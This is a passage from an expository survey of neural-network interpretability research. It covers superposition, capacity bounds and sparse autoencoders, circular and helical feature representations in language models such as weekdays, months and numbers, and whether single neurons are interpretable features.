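Elhage and colleagues trained networks with many combinations of sparsity and relative importance. They found that, with the ReLU, the second feature switched abruptly from missing to fully stored, or from sharing a dimension to having its own. They call this a phase change.

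They also trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon.

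### Reading five features from two numbers

The five features are labeled A, B, C, D and E in order around the pentagon, and each direction has length 1. Neighbors are 72° apart, so each causes a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on the other. Features that are not neighbors are 144° apart, and their dot product is cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The table shows the readings for two inputs and the outputs after adding a bias of −0.31 and applying the ReLU.

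| Feature | Reading, only A active | Output | Reading, B and E active | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.31 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| C | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

When only A is active, the ReLU alone removes the two negative readings, and the bias cancels the false readings of 0.31 on B and E. But the bias also cuts the true reading from 1 to 0.69. The network can partly make up for this with longer directions. At a length of 1.2 and with a bias of −0.45, A at full strength gives an output of 1 and the others still give 0, but A at half strength gives only 0.28. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues obtained also combined longer directions with a bias, though a smaller one.

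B and E are both neighbors of A, so when they are active together their false readings on A add up to 0.62. The bias removes only half of this, so the output is 0.31 for A, which is absent, and 0 for B and E, which are present. A better decoder could not fix the problem, because the directions of B and E add up to exactly the vector that A produces by itself at a strength of 0.62. Some other pairs are recovered correctly. If A and B are active at full strength, the output is exactly 1 for both and 0 for the rest.

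Such collisions are less common when features are sparse. If each feature is active 5% of the time, about 10% of the inputs that contain any active feature contain two or more. If each is active half the time, that share rises to 84%, and the pentagon becomes a poor way to store the features.

In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store up to 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. The features formed small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Each group was at right angles to the others, so a feature interfered only with members of its own group. This geometry changes when some features tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues also suspect it is too elegant to be true of real models.

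### From the toy model to language models

The broader hypothesis is that a trained network noisily simulates a much larger, sparser network in which every feature has its own neuron. For this to be true, the trained network must be able to compute with features that share space, as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another toy network to output the absolute value of each input, and it did so with fewer neurons than a separate circuit for each feature would need.

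Superposition would also explain why many neurons are polysemantic. In a version of the toy model with ten features and five hidden neurons, a neuron tended to respond to one feature when the features were dense and to several when they were sparse. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a network's features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons, every neuron will respond to several features even though none of the features overlap.

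*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives a different example. Four features A, B, C and D are equally common, never occur together, and each determine the next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts perfectly after A and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The training objective for language models therefore favors a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several features, even when there is no other neuron for it to overlap with. This was why neurons were still polysemantic when Bricken and colleagues tried to train models in which superposition was impossible.

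The toy model shows that training can lead to superposition, but the evidence that it occurs in language models is less direct. The evidence is mainly how many things these models seem to represent and the success of methods that assume superposition.

### How many features fit

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng ask how wide a layer must be for the next layer to recover its features with dot products. They assume that the activation vector is a sum of m feature directions, in amounts between −1 and 1, and that at most k of the amounts are nonzero. Each feature must have a probe vector whose dot product with the activation vector is within a tolerance ε of the true amount, for every combination of up to k active features. They prove that a width proportional to k² log m is enough and that a width proportional to (k² / log k) × log(m/k) is necessary,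 with constants that depend on ε.

The first half of the proof uses random directions. If no two directions have a dot product above ε/k, then k active features can't cause a total error above ε, even if all their errors have the same sign. Random directions can meet this condition when the width is about 4k² ln(m) / ε², where m is the number of features. For a million features, four of them active and a tolerance of 0.5, that is about 3,500 dimensions. A billion features would raise the required width only to about 5,300, whereas a million features with eight active would raise it to about 14,000. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width, but the number active at once can grow only with about the square root of the width.

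These figures look much worse than the earlier estimate, in which 20 active features out of a million caused almost no errors in 4,096 dimensions. They differ because the theorem covers the worst combination of active features, while the estimate was for a typical one.

A narrower layer is enough if features can be read by methods other than dot products. Methods from compressed sensing, the mathematics of rebuilding a sparse list from a few measurements, need a width proportional only to k log(m/k). They search the lists that fit the measurements for the one with the smallest total, which a single layer of a network cannot do. A layer can add a bias and apply a ReLU, but Garg and colleagues prove that this makes little difference. Just telling present features from absent ones still takes a width almost proportional to k², provided that k is less than the square root of m.

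This is compatible with the toy model, in which sharing was worthwhile only with the ReLU. Shi and colleagues explain that results of this kind often differ in the decoder, the data or the error they allow. When two features share one dimension, a ReLU decoder becomes almost perfect on average as the features become sparser, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The ReLU decoder still fails whenever both features are active. The toy model's loss gives these failures little weight if they are rare, but the theorem does not allow any.

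The theorem requires each feature's direction to be nearly at right angles to the other features' probe vectors, but not necessarily to their directions. The trained probe for French, for example, had no interference from formality, although the French and formality directions have a cosine of 0.6. A high cosine between two feature directions is therefore not enough to show that the features interfere. Garg and colleagues construct large sets of features in which all the directions are nearly parallel and every feature is still readable. These constructions need long vectors, and if all vectors must have a length close to 1, the features end up nearly at right angles again.

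This concerns what a layer could store, not whether training finds such an arrangement or how the model uses what it stores. A layer with a few thousand neurons can apply only a few thousand probes, so it cannot read a million features separately. Computing new features also takes more room than storing them, at least for some families of logical tasks that Shi and colleagues review.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

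On this view, finding a model's features is harder than training a probe, because there are no labels and the features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other. With more directions than dimensions, different combinations of features can produce the same vector. In the pentagon, the vector for A at full strength is also the sum of B and E at a strength of 1.62 each, if features can be that strong. A alone is the preferable explanation because it requires one active feature instead of two.

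A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns this preference into a training objective. It has two layers, like the toy model, but it goes the other way, from a few thousand numbers to a much longer list and back. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes the activation of each latent i from its own weights eᵢ and bias cᵢ:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the latents' directions dᵢ and a constant vector b:

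x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

|x − x̂|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The formula assumes that every dᵢ has length 1, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer. In the pentagon, the penalty is λ × 1 if the SAE represents the vector as A and λ × 3.24 if it represents it as B plus E, so training favors A. Researchers don't specify which features the SAE should find. After training, they look at the texts that activate a latent and try to describe what those texts have in common.

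The penalty also makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. If a vector contains 1 unit of a latent's direction, the loss at activation f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE's activation is 0.9 instead of 1. The TopK variant, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied to language models in 2024, drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest latent activations for each vector, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error alone. This removes the cause of shrinkage and lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly. Basic TopK, however, uses the same number for simple and complicated tokens.

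Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) over more powerful algorithms for recovering features from activations, partly because an SAE can handle billions of activation vectors. They also saw its limited power as an advantage, because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP block.

An SAE is not guaranteed to find the right directions, but there is theoretical reason to think that right directions can exist. *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (Liu, 2025) studies a function that sums the responses to many features, where each response depends only on the input's component along one direction. Liu's algorithm can choose inputs and observe the outputs. It finds every direction whose response is nonlinear, up to a small error and a possible reversal of sign, even when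 there are more directions than dimensions, provided that no two directions are nearly identical and no response changes too steeply. Linear responses cannot be separated, because v₁ · x + v₂ · x is the same function as (v₁ + v₂) · x. The algorithm is not an SAE, and a whole language model is not a simple sum of this kind, but the result shows that superposition alone does not make features unidentifiable.

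### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a very small language model, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors, and focused on an SAE with 4,096. Of these latents, 168 never fired in 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. They excluded both groups when judging how understandable the latents were.

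One of the researchers scored 162 units, a mix of latents and neurons, without knowing which were which, using examples of both weak and strong activation. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 meant, roughly, that the unit was quite understandable, and 0 meant that the scorer couldn't form a guess. The researchers also had Anthropic's model Claude write a description of each unit and use it to predict where the unit would fire in new text. Claude did this much better for latents than for neurons. When it used the descriptions to judge which tokens a unit makes more likely, it was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

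An SAE might find patterns in the text that the model doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the model's weights and training an SAE on the result. Many of that SAE's latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others, so the richer latents seem to depend on what the model has learned. They also examined a few latents closely, including one for Arabic script, and found that the latents' effects on the model's output fit their descriptions. This was an independent check, because SAE training uses only the activation vectors, not what the model does with them afterwards. An SAE trained on a second model with a different random start produced similar latents.

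It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, and about 12 million were live.

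Many latents had surprisingly general meanings. Some, including the Golden Gate Bridge latent, responded to the same thing in several languages and in images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. Another latent responded to many kinds of errors in code, such as misspelled variables and division by zero, in Python, C and Scheme, but not to a typo in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues held this latent at three times its maximum activation, Sonnet produced an error message for correct code. When they held it at a strongly negative value, Sonnet predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the error.

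Templeton and colleagues chose these examples because the latents were interesting, so the examples don't show how good a typical latent is. To test that, they compared random latents with random neurons, using a newer Claude model to write and test the descriptions. The latents were again easier to explain on average. They were also not just copies of neurons, since 82% of the latents they checked had a correlation of at most 0.3 with every neuron in the earlier layers.

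The SAEs lacked latents for many concepts Sonnet could use. Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how common it was. As a rule of thumb, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with about a billion working latents. Templeton and colleagues thought it likely that the full number of features was orders of magnitude larger than the number they had found, and that finding them all with this method would take more computing power than training Sonnet did. Larger SAEs also tend to split the latents of smaller SAEs into narrower ones, which makes the full number harder to define.

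The average of nearly 300 active latents is difficult to reconcile with the capacity theorem. With 34 million features, 300 of them active and a tolerance of 0.5, a model with random feature directions would need a width of about 25 million to guarantee accurate readings, and no known language model is close to that wide. If the latents are features, either bad combinations must be rare or the model must work without reading most features accurately. Many latents may also be fragments of features, and the true number of features active at once may be much smaller.

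### What the reconstruction leaves out

The SAE's reconstruction x̂ never exactly equals x, and the error affects the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the MLP's activation vectors with their reconstructions and comparing the resulting increase in the model's loss with the increase from setting the vectors to zero. By this measure, their main SAE kept 79% of the MLP's contribution, and their largest, with 131,072 latents, kept 94.5%. These percentages can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because they compare it with deleting the whole MLP, which is a drastic change. The last few percent may also depend on a very large number of rare features.

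Templeton and colleagues report that the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activation vectors. Gao and colleagues give a more informative figure for a TopK SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

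In 2024 Gurnee compared SAE errors in a small model with random errors of the same size and found that the SAE errors changed the model's predictions considerably more. The part that the SAE does not reconstruct therefore seems to contain something the model uses, rather than just noise. This is a serious obstacle to listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe, because a dangerous one could be in that part.

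A defender of superposition can answer that these problems come from the SAEs. Shrinkage, too few latents and too little training would all cause errors even if the model's activations were exactly sums of sparse features. TopK deals with shrinkage, and errors fall as SAEs grow. But the errors could also arise because some of what the model represents isn't a sum of sparse features, and their size doesn't show which explanation is right. Templeton and colleagues called superposition a useful but little-tested theory, and thought it plausible that some features take up several dimensions.

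Shi and colleagues still list the unexplained remainder, which researchers call dark matter, among the documented failures of these methods. They also list the errors that build up when researchers replace several parts of a model at once. Newer tools called transcoders approximate what an MLP block computes instead of reconstructing its activations, but they also leave a remainder. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a separate problem, in which superposition can add spurious connections between features to the model's weights. A better reconstruction of the activations would not remove these connections.

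An SAE can do well on several standard evaluations without having learned the model's own directions. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions hardly moved from their random starting points did nearly as well on these evaluations as fully trained ones. Evidence that a latent is a feature therefore has to come from tests on that particular latent.

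## The view that some features are circles and curves

In superposition, feature directions can overlap, but each feature still has exactly one direction. Some properties don't fit well on one direction. For example, the days of the week repeat in a cycle, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. Supporters of the multi-dimensional view say that such a property is one feature that takes up two or more dimensions, with its values lying along a circle or a curve.

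### Seven days in a plane

Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle of radius 1, spaced 360/7 (about 51.4) degrees apart. Each day then has a coordinate along each of two perpendicular directions.

| Day | Angle | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
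| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first direction alone gives the same reading for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. Tilting it by about 13 degrees separates these pairs but doesn't put the days in calendar order. From the highest reading to the lowest, they run Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Moving on by one day raises the reading for some days and lowers it for others, so no fixed amount of steering along that direction moves every day forward by one.

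Adding three days rotates any starting day by about 154 degrees in the plane, turning (x, y) into (−0.90x − 0.43y, 0.43x − 0.90y). Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), moves to Monday, at (1.00, 0.00), so the end of the week needs no extra rule. A network can compute this rotation easily because both new coordinates are weighted sums of the old ones.

### Defining a two-dimensional feature and finding one

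Any two directions span a plane, so a definition of a multi-dimensional feature has to exclude pairs of unrelated features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input in some set. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits the list into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions. The first is that the parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), as the latitude and longitude of places might be. The second is that the feature is a mixture of separate groups of points, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions, as dog breeds would be if each breed had its own axis and only one was active at a time. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible.

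The two readings in the weekday example are not independent, because when the first is −0.90, the second can only be 0.43 or −0.43. The mixture condition is harder to apply. A straight line through Thursday and Friday contains two of the seven days, so seven exact points are, strictly speaking, a mixture. Engels and colleagues therefore use two scores that measure the degree of each property. One is the least information that either part gives about the other under any rotation. The other is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. They concede that the resulting degree of reducibility may be subjective.

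To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of an SAE by the cosines between their directions. They then rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time and plotted the result along its principal components, the directions in which it varies most. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, three of the 1,000 groups showed the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. The researchers also found weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B. They could not tell why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

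A circle in a plot of activations may have no effect on what the model writes, so Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 of the same questions. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10. At the token for the day or month, the researchers moved the activation vector's position on the circle to that of another day or month and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole vector from another prompt. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answers indicated that the angle encodes the day.

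### Storing the day and doing the sum

These interventions show that later layers use the circle to identify the day, but not that they compute the answer by rotation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B instead works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation vector at layer 18 from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from a months question into a sum made the model write the expected sum, or the sum plus 100, over 60% of the time, and never a month. At the last token, where the model does the addition, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

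The addition does use circles, but they have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. Similar circles had appeared in earlier work on ordinary sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B and modelled the representation of a number a with nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

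The shape is a generalized helix, or spiral, which combines a straight line with several circles. Position along the line gives the number's size. The circle with period T = 10 gives the last digit, because 3, 13 and 23 all have the same position on it. Rotating a's position on each circle by b's angle gives the position of a + b. In GPT-J, MLP blocks 14 to 18 appear to do most of this computation.

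To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and replaced the vector for the first number with the fitted helix's vector for a different number. This raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the different number's real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with as many terms. The helix did less well on some other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it raised the score by 5.16, while the nine largest principal components raised it by 6.65, so the model probably represents something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

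### Why related values lie along a curve

One explanation for circular and curved features comes from *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025), which treats a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two, such as the number of days between two dates. The paper assumes that each value has its own direction and that the direction changes continuously with the value. Under these assumptions, a yearly cycle becomes a closed loop, and a timeline becomes a curve with two ends.

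They also assume that the cosine between the vectors for nearby values depends only on the distance d between those values, and is roughly 1 − cd² for some positive constant c. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, which here is about 2cd², so the vectors are about √(2c) × d apart. Adding up many such small steps gives a length along the curve that is proportional to the distance between the values. The straight-line distance between the vectors generally isn't proportional to it, because the curve bends.

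In GPT-2 small, the years from 1900 to 1999 lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but the later years were too far apart to match the calendar. Modell and colleagues then placed each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when OpenAI released the model. Distances along the curve matched this scale well, with a correlation of 0.99, but the fit is less impressive because they chose the scale after calendar distance had failed. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates.

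The theory also explains why a curve might bend into more dimensions than it seems to need. If a year z lies along a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with z. Adding a dimension for z² lets the next layer compute 2mz − z², which is highest at z = m. With m = 1945, the layer can detect years near 1945.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues trace the shapes to statistics of the text. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how many months apart they are. They prove that word embeddings trained on such counts have sines and cosines as coordinates, which puts the months in a circle. They also find the circle in simple word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, even after removing every sentence that mentions two months. It remains because many other words also vary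 with the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths for musical chords.

A circle is therefore weak evidence about how a model computes, since training text can produce one in a system that does no arithmetic. More elaborate shapes are also weak evidence until someone intervenes on them. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) decodes a map of the night sky from several models with about 100 billion parameters, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees in the better cases. Lee and colleagues list a spiral for the periodic table in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

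### How Claude counts characters

The clearest case of a model using a curve is predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains, although it receives only tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, does this. The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation takes six dimensions rather than one, even though a linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. Replacing the part of the vector in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether Haiku broke the line. Removing that part hurt its predictions mainly where the next token was a line break.

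Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension would not be enough. Keeping 150 counts far enough apart on a line would require some very long vectors, whereas a curve can separate them with vectors of similar length. The model also has to compare the count i with the line width k. If both lay on straight lines, their dot product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing rather than peaking when they match. On a circle, the dot product is the cosine of the difference between their angles, which is highest when they match.

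Some attention heads in Haiku rotate the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. The largest cosine between the probe directions for count and those for line width is about 0.25 in the residual stream and almost 1 inside such a head. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain. This is stronger evidence than a plot of a circle, because the shape explains how a later part of the model works.

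### A circle still lies in a flat plane

Do these cases refute the linear representation hypothesis? They count against the strong version if "linear" means that every feature has one direction. But Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), argues that the original definition mixed up two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, and that the second matters more. On this account, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and if a feature becomes more intense by scaling. The formula for an activation vector becomes

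x = a₁v₁(z₁) + a₂v₂(z₂) + a₃v₃(z₃) + …

where z is the feature's value, such as Tuesday, v(z) is the matching point on its circle or curve, and a is its intensity. The earlier formula is the special case in which v(z) never changes.

Engels and colleagues accept this in a footnote. They call their features linear because they lie in a flat subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. Most methods still work when features have more than one dimension. For example, a probe for Tuesday still finds a direction, because each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin that always represents the same day.

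The reply gives up the idea that each feature has its own direction. A continuous circle has infinitely many rays, and none is more basic than the others, so counting directions no longer gives the number of features. Lying in a flat subspace is also a very weak condition, since any set of vectors lies in one. The substance of the revised hypothesis is that features can be added and scaled, and both properties can fail to hold.

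In some small recurrent networks, the size of a feature's vector does not represent the feature's intensity. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks to repeat up to nine random tokens. The smallest ones, with 48 or 64 hidden units, store every token in the same dimensions and mark its position by the size of its vector. They call these concentric layers an onion representation. The number 0.472 stores the digits 4, 7 and 2 in a similar way, and multiplying by a fixed number can't isolate the middle digit. The token vectors do add up, but making one larger changes the token's position.

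To test this account, Csordás and colleagues tried to swap individual tokens in the stored sequence. In the two smallest networks, replacing a separate subspace for each position never worked, but swapping token vectors at the right scale worked 83% and 87% of the time. In networks with 1,024 units, the subspace method always worked. Networks may therefore learn onions when they are short of space, which is also the supposed reason for superposition.

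Features can also fail to combine by addition. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how language models represent a distribution with a given mean and spread. Adding the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new spread did not give the vector the models use when both change. Treating mean and spread as a single feature with a surface of values would avoid the problem, since addition need not hold within a feature, but this is another way of redescribing features until the hypothesis fits.

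### Is there anything between Tuesday and Wednesday?

Merging raises the question of when several dimensions make up one feature rather than several features that occur together. Olah suggests looking for continuity. For example, if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single feature. Engels and colleagues had found something like this in Mistral 7B, where "very early" moved a day toward the previous day and "very late" moved it toward the next.

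Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt they mean much. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. The model evidently represents the time of day, but not on the weekday circle.

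Uncertainty between two days doesn't produce activations in the gap between them either. When Gupta and colleagues used prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation vector stayed near one day's ray and moved toward the center as the odds became more even. This fits the idea that a vector's length represents intensity. They also replaced the weekday at the end of thousands of web excerpts with each of the other six. The surrounding text shifted the activations for all seven days together. After they subtracted this shift, seven separate clusters remained.

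*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the representations of the days of the week and found that distances along it matched changes in the model's output. However, Gupta and colleagues reproduced this smooth response only when they steered near the output, where a change in the vector passes almost directly into the scores for the next token. When they steered at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days.

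So the best-known circle, the days of the week, may be just seven points. Laying them out in calendar order still takes a plane, because a single direction can't preserve that order, but the positions between them may not represent anything. The days of the week are an unusually discrete concept, though, and Gupta and colleagues have not tested continuous ones such as color.

### How an SAE breaks up a curve

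An SAE can't represent a circle with one latent, because each latent has a single direction. Suppose an SAE only has to rebuild the seven days of the week from the table. Four latents, pointing both ways along the two axes, are enough to rebuild every day exactly, even though activations can't be negative. The sparsity penalty increases with the sum of the activations, which averages 1.27 over the seven days. With seven latents, one pointing at each day, the sum is always 1. Training therefore favors seven latents for a two-dimensional feature, and neighboring latents overlap with a cosine of 0.62.

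If the points fill the whole circle, adding latents always helps a little. A point halfway between two neighboring latents needs a total activation of 1.11 with seven latents and 1.03 with 14. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on such a circle and found that they slightly lowered their loss by covering it with more latents, each active on a smaller part. Modell and colleagues suspect that this causes much feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones.

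Haiku's character count shows the same pattern. Ten latents cover the 150 counts. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Two or three are active at a time, and together they rebuild the curve closely, with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues consider both the ten latents and the curve valid descriptions of the same thing, but the curve is simpler.

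Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curve. It can capture the curve with a few latents that span its subspace, shatter it into latents that each cover a separate stretch, or dilute it across many redundant, partly overlapping latents. They tested five types of SAE on Llama3.1-8B and mostly found dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Reconstructing a shape took many more latents than the shape has dimensions.

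This could explain why steering with a single latent is often unreliable, since it pushes the vector off the curve instead of along it. It also casts doubt on the original search method, which groups latents by cosine similarity and can miss latents that belong together because those on distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the groups better by using which latents fire together and which exclude each other.

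*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) instead treats the one-dimensional features as basic. It examines only how strongly twelve month-related latents from a large SAE fire, ignoring their directions. These activations alone produce a curved shape, so correlated one-dimensional features are enough to create one. However, the latents were picked by inspection, and an SAE that had split a real circle into separate latents would produce the same correlations.

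## The view that single neurons are already the features

When an SAE splits a curve into ten pieces, it is hard to tell how much of the splitting comes from the model rather than the SAE. Studying the model's own neurons avoids this problem because it requires no second network. Some researchers now argue that most neurons, analyzed properly, are features. They could keep Elhage and colleagues' definition of a feature, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and add that today's models are large enough to do this for most of the properties they represent.

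### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known evidence against the view that single neurons are features is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, neurons in Anthropic's one-layer model had a median interpretability score of 0 on a scale that went up to 14. That same year, researchers at OpenAI used language models to explain neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by their most generous measure.

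Some neurons seemed readable. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) studied OPT, a family of models from Meta, and found many neurons in the early layers that detect particular tokens or short phrases. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five models trained from different random starting weights and found that between 1 and 5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a neuron in another model. These neurons usually had a clear meaning. Superposition seemed to explain the others, and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

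### Each neuron has two poles

Neurons in most recent models are slightly more complicated than the simple kind with one input vector. They have two, called the gate vector and the up vector. If g and u are the dot products of these vectors with the residual stream, the neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost 0. When g = 3, the activation is about 8.6 for u = 3 and about −8.6 for u = −3. When g = −3, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation is only about 0.4 in size for either value of u.

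A strongly positive activation adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector w to the residual stream, and a strongly negative one adds a multiple of −w. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, explain why the poles can have separate meanings. When g is large, the activation is close to g × u, which equals

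¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

The positive pole responds most strongly to inputs along the sum of the gate and up vectors, and the negative pole to inputs along their difference. If the two vectors have the same length, the sum and the difference are at right angles. A neuron could therefore respond to Texas at one pole and to cheese at the other, and it would look polysemantic to anyone who treated it as one unit. The poles are not fully independent, though, because one subtracts whatever the other adds.

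*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) points out that many earlier studies assumed that only positive inputs to the nonlinearity carry a signal, an assumption that holds for models with ReLUs.

### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the early evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce much of that evidence, including OpenAI's 1.7% figure.

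The argument starts with InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied closely. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made the neurons seem even harder to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn, and found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

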